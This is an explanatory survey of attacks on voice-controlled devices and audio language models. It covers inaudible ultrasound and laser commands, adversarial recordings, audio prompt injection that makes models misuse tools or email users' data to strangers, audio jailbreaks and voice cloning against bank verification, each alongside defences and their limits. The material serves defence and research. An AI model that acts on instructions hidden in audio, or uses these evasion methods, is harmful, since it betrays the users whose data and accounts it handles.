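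After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". That should prevent many needless stops. But the cars will now act on this new input, so Waymo will have to protect it from forgery as carefully as the sensors.

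## How can microphones be protected from commands that people cannot hear?

A microphone emits no signal, so its designer cannot protect it by marking outgoing pulses, as a LiDAR designer can. Smart speakers, phones and some cars act on whatever speech the microphone delivers. Since 2017, researchers have used ultrasound and lasers to give these devices voice commands that nobody in the room can hear. Both methods exploit the microphone hardware, so a better speech recogniser does not prevent them.

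### How ultrasound turns into speech

People hear sounds up to about 20 kHz. Inside a phone, the microphone's signal passes through an amplifier, then through a filter that removes everything above the audible range, and then to a converter that digitises it. Ideally the voltage would be proportional to the sound pressure s. In practice it also contains a small squared term:

output = as + bs²

Here a and b are constants, and b is so small that the second term hardly affects ordinary speech. But suppose an attacker uses recorded speech, m, to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, so that s = (1 + m) cos(2πft). Since cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x, the squared term is

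bs² = (b/2)(1 + m)² + (b/2)(1 + m)² cos(4πft)

and what remains after the filter is

(b/2)(1 + m)² = b/2 + bm + (b/2)m².

The filter removes the term as and the cosine part because both are ultrasonic. The term bm is a copy of the speech at its normal pitch that exists only inside the device. The last term, m², is a distortion that some defences use as evidence of an attack.

The filter does not prevent this because it comes after the parts that create the copy. Moving it in front of the amplifier would not be enough. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) measured the microphone component's output before it reached the separate amplifier and found the audible copy already there.

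The strength of the false speech depends on the square of the ultrasonic pressure, so halving the pressure cuts the false speech to a quarter. This limits the attacker's range and means an imperfect shield can still help. A shield that lets through a tenth of the pressure leaves a hundredth of the false speech.

### How light turns into speech

A laser whose brightness follows the waveform of speech can also produce a signal in a microphone. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, opened a microphone and aimed a laser at its parts to find out why. The strongest signal came from the chip that reads the membrane's movement, because light creates a small electric current in a semiconductor. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that signal disappeared, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They think the membrane vibrates because it heats and cools as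 the light brightens and dims, which is a known effect.

### From DolphinAttack to language models

The DolphinAttack team tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. Nearly all accepted ultrasonic commands, at distances from 2 to 175 centimetres, and an Audi Q3's navigation system accepted one from 10 centimetres. Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal made the same discovery in parallel. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), they report that their attack always worked on an Android phone 3 metres away and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away.

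Attacking from farther away takes more power, but at higher power the attacker's loudspeaker also distorts the ultrasound, which makes the command audible. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in another paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, avoided this by using an array of dozens of small speakers and reached 7.6 metres. Their attack failed when doors and windows were closed.

Light does not have that limitation. Sugawara's team disclosed their attack in November 2019, and all 17 devices they tested accepted commands. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, they controlled two smart speakers from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. They also controlled one from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window. Phones were harder to control, with ranges of 5 to 10 metres even with a much stronger laser. Through linked accounts, the researchers could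 unlock a Tesla and a Ford and start the Ford, but they could not drive either car away.

The most recent work, *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), extends the ultrasonic attack to language models that people talk to. An ordinary loudspeaker sent long spoken prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, an iPhone 14 Pro recorded them, and the model received transcripts of the recordings. Grok-4 did not refuse 78% of the harmful requests at 1 metre and 76% at 4 metres. These rates depend on the wording of the prompts as well as on the sound, so the accuracy of the transcripts is a better measure of the microphone's weakness. With background noise, only 2% to 4% of the words were wrong.

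In a listening test, 32 people could not tell whether the hidden signal was present. But part of the signal lay below 20 kHz, where some children can hear, and the youngest participant was 21. The researchers also passed recordings to the models instead of attacking the phone's own assistant, so they did not have to wake it or get past the lock screen.

### Keeping ultrasound out

A microphone that does not respond to ultrasound would not pick up commands sent that way. The DolphinAttack tests suggest this is practical, because the iPhone 6 Plus resisted every control command and responded to the wake phrase only from 2 centimetres. But owners cannot replace the microphone in a device already sold, and manufacturers would have to wait for the next model to change it.

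*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over a microphone and absorbs ultrasound, which can carry commands that people cannot hear. Speech enters through side channels, while small cavities resonate at different frequencies and absorb the ultrasound. Each cavity works only over a narrow band, so earlier designs would have needed about 13 of them to cover 16 to 40 kHz. MetaGuardian needs only three because its cavities are a tenth of a millimetre apart, close enough to influence one another.

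In tests on five phones, including the iPhone 16 Pro and Pixel 8 Pro, and four smart speakers, the cover blocked every ultrasonic attack at the ranges where earlier papers had reported success, and more than 93% at half a metre. With 30 attempts per attack, even a perfect result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The devices understood all the ordinary commands from 20 volunteers.

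Ning and colleagues consider close-range attacks a limited threat because they need conspicuous equipment. That argument is weaker now that *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) has described a portable version and the 2026 attack has needed only an ordinary loudspeaker. The cover should weaken the loudspeaker attack, since it filters the frequencies that attack uses, but the team ran its tests before that attack was published.

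The cover is also bulky. The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 millimetres, and a smart speaker needs a separate block for each microphone. The cover may interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture control, and it does not stop radio interference that enters the circuits directly. It is also unclear whether it would stop ultrasound that travels through a table into the device, the route that *SUAD* (2025) demonstrates.

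### Cancelling the command

If a device can measure the incoming ultrasound, it can calculate the false speech the ultrasound produces and subtract it. Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit that does this before the signal reaches the filter. Ordinary speech would pass unchanged because it is unrelated to any ultrasound in the room. The method targets the cause, but it requires new hardware.

Other defences cancel the attack in the air. A system called AIC sends out its own ultrasound from an extra set of speakers, and Ning and colleagues put its success rate above 90%. *SUAD* also uses ultrasound to disrupt hidden commands. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) object in *EarArray* that AIC has to transmit constantly, which may cause headaches and nausea in people and drive away pets. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that unrelated ultrasonic sources can also mix into audible noise. This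 noise would be a nuisance in a living room, but it could also reveal an attack.

### Detecting what the attack leaves behind

Software can instead look for the m² term. Squaring speech produces some energy below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost none, and this energy rises and falls with the words. Roy and colleagues built a detector, LipRead, that searches for this pattern. It caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

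If half the clips in the test were attacks, the two figures imply that LipRead wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine commands. At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have about four rejected each week, which is probably too many for a device that people buy for convenience.

The evidence for an earlier detector is much weaker. DolphinAttack trained a classifier to recognise distortion in the recovered speech, and it correctly sorted all 14 test clips, seven of which were attacks. A detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

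Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can erase the traces. Roy's team argues that any signal added to hide the low-frequency energy either damages the command or adds suspicious energy of its own. The *EarArray* paper says a sophisticated attacker can remove the traces. Roy's argument is convincing for the m² term, which follows from the algebra, but a real detector also has to find that term in recordings from many different microphones.

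Differences between current phones can cause problems for detectors such as LipRead. Ning's team recorded one attack command 30 times on each of several devices and calculated three features of the kind LipRead uses. One feature differed by 81% between devices, and the method accepted the attack as genuine on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro. The team was promoting a rival defence and used only one command, so this does not prove that LipRead cannot be recalibrated, but it suggests that a manufacturer would have to tune and test the detector for each phone model.

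Another kind of detector compares the audible speech with any ultrasound left in the recording. Ling and colleagues found that this could work on a Redmi Note 12. On the iPhone 14 Pro and a commercial microphone, however, the ultrasound produced the false speech before the built-in filter removed it, so the detector had no ultrasound to compare with the command. NormDetect, a software defence from 2023, looks for features of normal speech that the attack lacks.

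### Comparing several microphones

*EarArray* detects ultrasonic commands by comparing how loud they are at microphones on different sides of a device. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 centimetres, so it bends round a smart speaker 10 centimetres wide and reaches every side at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is only 1.4 centimetres, and the speaker casts a sharp acoustic shadow. A command that is much louder at one microphone than at the one behind it therefore probably arrived as ultrasound.

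The method detected hidden commands with 99% accuracy and also estimated the attacker's direction. It depends less on the characteristics of each microphone than trace detection does. But the team used purpose-built arrays with microphones on different sides. The commercial smart speakers it surveyed had microphones only on top, and one had just two, fewer than the three the method needs. Phones often have enough microphones, but outside developers usually cannot read each one separately, so the manufacturer would have to add the method through an update.

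Comparing the signals from a device's microphones can also expose a laser attack, because the beam normally hits only one of them. None of the devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested appeared to make this check. The check would not stop every attacker, because the team also controlled a speaker from 10 metres with a modified laser flashlight whose beam covered the whole device.

### Blocking light

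A small opaque barrier inside the microphone can stop the laser and let speech through, because sound bends around corners, unlike a light beam. The barrier has to block infrared and ultraviolet light as well as visible light. Opaque resin over the chip helps but leaves the membrane exposed. Fabric is unreliable. Controlling the cloth-covered Google Home Mini took 32 times as much laser power as controlling the uncovered Google Home, but a stronger laser still did it from 20 metres.

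Ning's resin cover blocked all the light from a laser pointer at five angles. The team measured the light with a sensor and did not try to inject commands, but an opaque cover would very likely block them if it covered every microphone opening. For devices without a barrier, *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) describes a machine-learning detector for the traces that laser light leaves in a recording. An owner can also move the speaker away from the window at no cost.

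### Asking for confirmation

A device can limit the damage from a false command by requiring a second step before it unlocks a door or spends money. A spoken PIN is the simplest, but its value depends on how many guesses the device allows. With three guesses at a four-digit PIN, an attacker succeeds 0.03% of the time. Sugawara's team found a popular smart lock with no limit on guesses. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 PINs took 36 hours and opened the door.

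An attacker can also overhear a PIN and reuse it. Asking a random question instead prevents this, provided the attacker cannot hear the question. A tap on an unlocked phone is safer still because it does not use the microphone. Confirmation makes voice control less convenient, so it makes sense to require it only for commands that could cause real harm. Manufacturers have to choose those commands carefully, since some systems required a PIN to unlock the front door but not to open the garage.

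| Defence | Reported result | Errors on genuine speech | Can software add it to devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone that rejects ultrasound | iPhone 6 Plus resisted all control commands | None expected | No |
| Resin cover | 100% blocked at published ranges, over 93% at 0.5 metres | None with 20 volunteers | No, but owners can attach one |
| Cancelling with ultrasound (AIC) | Over 90% blocked | No figure | No, it needs extra speakers |
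| Trace detection (LipRead) | 98% of attacks detected | About 3%, if half the test clips were attacks | Yes, with tuning for each model |
| Comparing microphones (*EarArray*) | 99% accuracy | Included in the accuracy | Only with three or more well-placed microphones |
| Confirmation | Depends on the number of guesses | An extra step for the user | Yes |

### Commands anyone could hear

Even a microphone perfectly protected from ultrasound and light would still pick up ordinary speech. Someone can shout through a letterbox, or play a command through a television or a hacked loudspeaker when nobody is home. A command in a video can set off every assistant within earshot, and an attacker can disguise a command as music or a harmless sentence. Recognising the owner's voice helps only if the device checks the whole command. In 2019, Apple and Google phones checked only the wake phrase, and synthetic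 voices from a public website passed this check on all four of the phones and tablets that Sugawara's team tested.

Confirmation is the only defence in the table that also works against these attacks, and manufacturers can add it without new hardware. They should therefore add it first, for any command that opens a door, moves money or controls a vehicle. Shielded microphones can follow in the next generation of devices and would also protect the many commands too minor to confirm.

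## How can speech recognisers and audio language models withstand altered recordings?

A shielded microphone blocks commands sent by ultrasound or laser, but not changes an attacker has already made to a recording. A voicemail, podcast or video soundtrack can contain such changes and still sound normal to listeners. With older systems, the usual harm was a wrong transcript. Some audio language models can also search the web, download files and send email, so an altered recording can make them take actions the user never asked for.

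### Why people and models get different words

A speech recogniser typically receives sound as 16,000 numbers a second, so a five-second clip gives an attacker 80,000 numbers to adjust. The effects of tiny adjustments add up, as they do with pixels in a picture, and the attacker keeps adjusting until the model outputs the sentence they chose. People miss the change because it is very quiet or louder parts of the recording mask it.

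In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got this to work every time against Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser, though listeners could sometimes notice the change. In 2019 a team led by Yao Qin used masking to hide the change from listeners and also succeeded every time, against Google's Lingvo. The team designed another version to survive playback in a room. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues rebuilt that version for *WaveGuard* (2021), and it worked on 47% of 100 clips. Another early attack, which used a single noise that garbles almost any speech it is mixed with, succeeded on 81% of clips in the same tests. All of these were white-box attacks, and all except the single noise had to be recalculated for each recording.

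### When the model can act

When a user asks an audio language model to summarise a recorded meeting, the model should treat the recording as data, but it can also follow instructions in the audio. In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides an instruction in the recording. The attacker in a jailbreak is instead the user, who wants a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

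*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an injection attack called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording without knowing what the user will ask, and the result sounds like the original with a little natural echo. The team tested 13 models for six kinds of misbehaviour, from claiming the audio was empty to delivering phishing links and misusing tools. Average success rates were 79% to 96% on user requests the team had not used to prepare the attack. In the tool tests, models searched for sensitive terms, downloaded a file from the attacker's address or emailed the user's calendar entries to a stranger.

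The calculation requires full access to a model, but many companies publish open versions of their commercial models. Chen and colleagues took recordings that had worked on open models and sent them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. Between 14% and 98% of the recordings worked again, depending on the agent and the misbehaviour. For tool misuse, the range was 41% to 65%. Most of the lowest rates were for an agent whose language model differed from the one the team had used to prepare the recordings.

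An attacker can succeed by altering only a small part of a recording. Changing 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip worked 58% of the time on one small model, so a service that checks only a sample of each recording could easily miss the attack.

### Attacks played through the air

Chen and colleagues gave the models audio files directly. Attacking a device from across a room is harder because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort the sound. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) played a four-second noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model. They wanted the model to output "Hey Qwen", as if someone had spoken a wake phrase.

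A noise designed to survive distortion worked in all ten runs, even when the model was given system instructions to ignore background noise, whereas a noise calculated without allowing for distortion never worked. The test was small, with one laptop, one phone and one model, and the team did not attack a working assistant, but it does show that the attack can work when the noise is played through the air.

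The team also tried cleaning the sound before the model received it:

- Noise-reduction software stopped the recorded attack only at its strongest setting. At three-quarters strength, the attack still worked every time.
- Changing the sample rate by 20% in either direction stopped the recorded attack, but the original file still worked.
- EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound and then rebuilds it, stopped the recorded attack at every setting. It also stopped the original file at all but the highest quality, where half the runs succeeded.

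Compression is therefore the most promising of the three, but only against an attacker who does not expect it. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker could account for compression when calculating the alteration, just as they had accounted for the distortions of a room.

### Comparing two transcripts

WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues built, makes use of the fact that hidden commands are fragile. For each recording, the software:

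1. transcribes the recording
2. distorts a copy, for example by lowering its sample rate and raising it again, and transcribes the copy
3. counts the character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one
4. raises an alarm if the result, called the character error rate, is above a threshold.

In one of the team's examples, an attack made a recogniser transcribe "this is no place for you" as "hey google", and most of the distortions restored the original sentence. The two transcripts are 24 and 10 characters long, so turning one into the other takes at least 14 character edits, which gives an error rate of at least 14 ÷ 24, or 58%. If a distortion only changes "turn the light on" to "turn the lights on", the rate is 1 ÷ 18, or about 6%.

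Hussain and colleagues measured WaveGuard by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attacked recording a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. WaveGuard scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the early attacks. The single garbling noise was the hardest to detect because it damages a sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one. Distorting a clip took at most 0.8 seconds on a processor that needed 2.5 to 4.2 seconds to transcribe one, and the two transcriptions can run at the same time.

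An attacker who knows about WaveGuard can look for a change to the recording that produces the target sentence in both transcripts. A similar attack completely defeated an earlier detector, which checked whether the transcript of a recording's opening matched the start of the full transcript. Hussain and colleagues found that simple compression and filtering were also vulnerable.

Two distortions held up better. One reduces the sound to a mel spectrogram, a coarse record of the loudness of each pitch band over time, and rebuilds the audio from it. The other describes the sound with a simple model of the human vocal tract. Both keep mainly the features that carry speech, so a hidden command has to change those features to survive. With the mel spectrogram, the attacker could not easily do this without adding noise that people would clearly notice.

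### Detecting a hijacked language model

WaveGuard is harder to use with an audio language model because the model answers a request instead of producing a transcript. Chen and colleagues adapted it by comparing the model's next-word probabilities before and after distorting the audio. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four distortions they tried, which is little better than guessing. They did not try the mel spectrogram, one of the two distortions that had best resisted informed attackers, so a better adaptation may be possible.

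Warning Voxtral-Mini, a small open model, about the attack barely helped. When the team added an explanation and an example of the attack to the model's prompt, the success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings. This check almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it could not process the audio, because such answers look normal.

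The team detected attacks somewhat better by hiding part of the audio from the model and measuring how much its predictions changed, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were between 21% and 36%.

The best results came from inspecting the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. AudioHijack works partly by shifting attention from the user's request to the recording. A detector subtracts the attention on the request from the attention on the recording, and a simple classifier checks the result for the pattern typical of an attack. The detector caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (precision).

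Chen and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows about the detector shifts attention less strongly to avoid it. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the attacks. The attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half the test samples were attacks, the original figures imply false alarms on about 2% of clean recordings. A service that processes 10,000 recordings a day, one of them an attack, would then get about 190 false alarms. The same calculation for the adaptive test gives about 770. A service could tolerate these false alarms if each one only switched off the model's tools for that recording, but not if each one blocked the user's request.

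### Replacing the affected signals

Adversarial training could in principle harden these models too, but it takes a lot of computation and covers only the attacks that developers foresee. Two defences that need less computation leave the model's weights unchanged. Their developers tested them against jailbreaks but not against prompt injection.

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, use activation patching, which replaces the outputs of the neurons that an attack affects most. The method has four steps:

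1. Run clean and attacked versions of the same recordings through the model, and measure how much each neuron's output changes on average.
2. Select the neurons that change most, such as the top 5%.
3. When a new recording arrives, make a cleaned copy with noise-reduction software, run it through the model and store the selected neurons' outputs.
4. Run the original recording through the model, but replace the selected outputs with the stored ones.

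Without a defence, the attacks succeeded against Qwen2-Audio about 79% of the time. Patching stopped up to 99% of them. Patching 5% of the neurons in the model's language part did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers, and it raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.6% to 3.2%.

However, the safety test took the replacement outputs from the true clean recording, which a real system would not have. The team used noise-reduced copies only to test usefulness. The results therefore do not show how well patching stops attacks when the system has to clean the sound itself. Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2% of the same attacks, so they were probably easy to disrupt, although it made ordinary answers worse. The team had also calculated the attacks against the undefended model. Patching triples the computation.

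The scoring method can also overstate safety, because it can count a meaningless answer as safe. Djanibekov and colleagues also tried adding a constant to some neurons in the audio part of the model. This blocked many attacks, but the model got 86% of words wrong on clear speech.

### Adding a protective sound

Adversarial methods can also make a model safer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, add a fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. To create the pattern, they:

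1. applied three known attacks to 50 harmful spoken requests
2. calculated how strongly each of 128 frequency bands affects refusal and how strongly it affects transcription
3. divided the effect on refusal by the effect on transcription, and kept the 48 bands with the highest scores
4. adjusted the pattern within those bands, in small steps, until the model tended to refuse the attacked requests.

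The word error rate depends heavily on which bands the pattern covers. For Qwen2-Audio, it was 6.9% without the defence and 8.7% with it, but 26.9% when the pattern covered every band.

Across four models and six attacks, ALMGuard cut the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. The headline figure of 4.6% is for a single attack, AdvWave, which adds calculated noise to the request. ALMGuard seems to counter unusual sound better than persuasive wording, since the success rate for persuasively worded harmful requests fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%.

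ALMGuard is also weak against an attacker who has the pattern. On LLaMA-Omni, it cut AdvWave's success rate from 78.1% to 2.9%, but when Jin and colleagues included the pattern in the attack's calculation, the success rate was only 11.9% lower than without a defence, so about two attacks in three still worked. All the other defences they tested did worse. Every copy of a model uses the same pattern, so one leak would expose them all.

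### Sounds that are not there

An audio language model can also be wrong about what an unaltered recording contains. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a recording of waves and asked whether seagulls were audible. The model correctly answered no, but when they asked how far away the seagulls seemed, it described seagulls that were not there.

To reduce such errors, the team created AHA-Guard, a training set of 120,000 examples. It is not a filter and does not look for hidden changes. The team:

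1. selected recordings whose human-written descriptions agreed
2. used a language model to invent sounds that were absent, some plausible for the scene and some random
3. wrote questions that asked about these sounds or assumed they were present, and added a voice to some recordings that claimed to have heard them
4. paired a correct answer with a wrong one for each question, and trained the model to prefer the correct answer.

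The training examples include questions about real sounds so that the model does not learn to deny everything. When questions assumed that a plausible but absent sound was there, training reduced the share that misled Qwen2.5-Omni from 79% to 40%. When a voice in the recording also mentioned the sound, the share fell only from 97% to 87%. Someone who wants a monitoring system to report a false event may therefore only need to talk about it near the microphone. On direct questions about plausible sounds, training raised the error rate from 28% to 33%.

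### What protection costs

Two comparisons measure how much each defence reduces a model's usefulness. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and also measured delay and how often the models refused harmless requests. The two studies used different attacks, so their success rates are not comparable.

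| Defence | Study | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt (AdaShield) | Peng and colleagues | 53.7% | 34.1% | Up to 6.3% lower accuracy |
| Output filter (LLaMA-Guard) | Peng and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.7% | Little lost accuracy |
| Output filter (Azure) | Peng and colleagues | 53.7% | 43.1% | Little lost accuracy |
| Input filter (VoiceShield) | Feng and colleagues | 24.5% | 16.5% | Refusals of harmless requests up from 17.1% to 30.7% |
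| Defensive prompt | Feng and colleagues | 24.5% | 6.4% | Refusals of harmless requests up from 17.1% to 46.1% |

LLaMA-Guard seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, since it protects almost as well as the best prompt and barely affects ordinary answers. It also more than doubled the number of attempts successful attacks needed, which gives a service more time to notice the attacker and block the account. But no defence in the JALMBench tests came close to stopping AdvWave, which succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 76% with the best one. An output filter checks for harmful content, so it would probably let through a harmless-looking sentence such as "the audio is empty".

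The defensive prompt in the 2026 study was much more effective, but with it the models refused nearly half of all harmless requests. They would probably refuse less often in everyday use, because the harmless requests in the test cover the same themes as the harmful ones. Even so, many users would switch off an assistant that refused a quarter of their requests.

Delay is a smaller concern, because VoiceShield added 0.14 seconds to requests that took about six seconds to answer and saved time on requests it blocked. However, it hardly helped when an attacker tried up to 20 versions of the same request, with different accents, emotions and other speaking styles. At least one version worked for 46% of requests without VoiceShield and 44% with it.

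A model's design can matter as much as any added defence. In the JALMBench tests, LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of plain harmful requests in text but 58.9% of the same requests in speech. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 6.9% and 7.3%. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests in speech, even if the underlying language model has passed them in text.

### Limits outside the model

None of these defences is reliable against an informed attacker, so a voice agent needs limits that still hold when its model has been fooled. The most basic is to treat recorded sound as data and never as an instruction. The model processes the request and the recording together, so it cannot guarantee this. The guarantee has to come from the program that runs the model, which can identify which input is the uploaded file.

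If the user asks for a summary of a recording, the program can run the model without tools. If the task requires an action, the program can split the work between two models. The first, which has no tools, extracts a date or a name from the recording, and the program checks that the result is a date or a name. The second, which has tools but never receives the sound, then acts on that result. Passing on a full transcript would be less safe, because it could contain the attacker's instruction as text.

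This separation is harder in live conversation, where the user's voice and sound from a nearby loudspeaker reach the same microphone. Limiting the assistant's permissions still helps. The attack that emailed calendar entries needed access to the calendar and permission to email any address. An assistant that could email only the user's existing contacts could not have sent the entries to a stranger.

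Confirmation is worth requiring here for actions that are hard to undo, and it also guards against inaudible commands. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that it helps. Voxtral-Mini often asked for permission before sending the email, and that attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% on two other models. But this was only the model's tendency, which an attacker can try to override. The program should require a tap on a screen whatever the model does, and the screen should show the actual recipient and content, not the model's description of them.

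Asking users to confirm actions works only if they read what they approve. If an attack gets past the model 80% of the time and the user wrongly approves 5% of the resulting requests, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. That rises to 40% if the assistant asks so often that the user approves half of those requests without reading them.

These limits do not prevent a false summary, because the model can omit or invent a sentence without using a tool. For important recordings, such as evidence or emergency calls, a service could run two unrelated models and have a person review any recording on which they disagree. Attacks designed for one model often fail on another, especially one from a different family, though an attacker with access to both could try to fool them at once.

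## Can a system tell a live speaker from a synthetic voice?

Some banks and tax offices accept a caller's voice as proof of identity, although a program can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. A phone system can run three checks on a voice. Speaker verification compares it with a stored sample to decide whether both come from the same person. Spoofing detection looks for signs that a speech generator or a loudspeaker produced the sound. Liveness detection tries to confirm that a person is speaking at that moment. A good enough clone passes speaker verification, and a fraudster who speaks in their own voice passes the other two checks.

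### How a voice becomes a vector

To enrol in voice authentication, a customer repeats a fixed phrase. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* needs at least three strong recordings of "My voice is my password". Australia's tax office has callers say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to the ATO's *Voice authentication*.

In a typical modern system, a neural network called a speaker encoder turns the recordings into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it to give similar vectors for the same person and different vectors for different people. When the customer next calls, the encoder calculates a new vector b, and the software compares it with the stored vector a, often by cosine similarity:

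similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, and the bars denote a vector's length. If each vector had only two numbers, a stored voice of (3, 4) and a new one of (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while a stranger's voice of (4, −3) would score 0. The system accepts any caller whose score is above a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for changes in the customer's voice. Lloyds and HSBC promise to recognise a customer who has a cold, and this tolerance also leaves room for an imitation. Many cloning programs calculate a speaker vector from a sample of the victim's voice and generate speech to match it. The bank checks for much the same match. An attacker can also make many clones, score them with a public encoder and use the clone that scores highest.

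The usual measure of such a system is the equal error rate (EER). A higher acceptance threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of customers rejected. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports an EER of about 5% for a standard verification system when the impostors used their own voices, and a much higher EER when they used cloned voices.

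### What detectors look for

Most detectors of synthetic speech are neural networks trained on genuine and fake recordings. A speech generator may leave traces such as unnatural changes in pitch, or a faint regular pattern from the stage that produces the sound wave. Developers rarely specify which traces to look for and instead let the network find whatever separates the two groups of recordings.

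A replayed recording of genuine speech contains no traces of synthesis. A detector can instead look for the echo of a second room or the distortion of a loudspeaker. It can also look for signs that a mouth is near the microphone, such as the small bursts of air from a "p" or "b". These signs are weak on a phone line, which removes much of the low-frequency sound. An attacker who feeds synthetic speech directly into the line avoids the loudspeaker and the room, and can add recorded breaths.

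Asking the caller to repeat random words stops a fraudster from playing an old recording, which could work against the fixed phrases used by Lloyds and the tax office. But a speech generator can say any text it is given, and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, lets the fraudster read the words out. The check then depends on noticing the delay these programs add, which shrinks as they get faster.

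### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public contests in detecting fake speech. The first, in 2015, covered artificial speech, and the second, in 2017, covered replayed speech, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) covered both.

For the fifth contest, the organisers replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with recordings of more than 4,000 people on many kinds of device. The test set for the detection track has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes from 16 attacks, none of which appear in the training data. The people who built the test attacks could try their clones on stand-in verification systems and detectors, then improve the clones before submitting them.

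Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates (EERs) of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the supplied data reached 8.61%. Entrants who could use outside data and large pre-trained speech models did better, reaching 2.59% at best.

As with altered recordings, most alarms would be false if fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 daily calls are synthetic, and a detector misses 2.59% of fakes and wrongly flags 2.59% of real callers. It would catch nearly all 10 fakes but also flag about 259 genuine customers. The bank can ask flagged callers security questions, but an emergency line could not safely delay a caller on the same evidence.

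The EER also applies only if someone has found the right threshold. A bank has to set one before it knows which calls are fake, so the organisers also scored each entry at a threshold fixed in advance. They used −0.64, on a scale where a higher score means more likely genuine. The entry with the 2.59% EER accepted every fake because its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the threshold. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but a buyer who looked only at the EER would not know to do it.

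Seven of the 16 attacks use fakes that the organisers altered with adversarial filters. The Malafide filter is meant to get a fake past a detector, and the Malacopula filter is meant to get it past speaker verification. Malacopula increased the threat from the clone that had been least effective against speaker verification.

Newer detectors work well against these filters. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 3.60% on the same test. Its highest error for any attack, 7.74%, was on unfiltered clones from YourTTS, a ready-made program. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) describes a commercial detector with an EER of 0.14%, which caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including both filters. But the filtered fakes date from 2024, so nobody designed them to beat either detector, whereas an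 adaptive attacker would adjust the filter to the detector in use.

### Fakes from the internet

Detectors have done much worse on fakes that people circulate than on earlier benchmarks. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio, along with video and images, from social media and from users of deepfake-detection platforms. The area under the curve (AUC) of the best open-source audio detectors was 48% lower on this material than on the earlier benchmarks. A drop that large would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but worse than forensic analysts.

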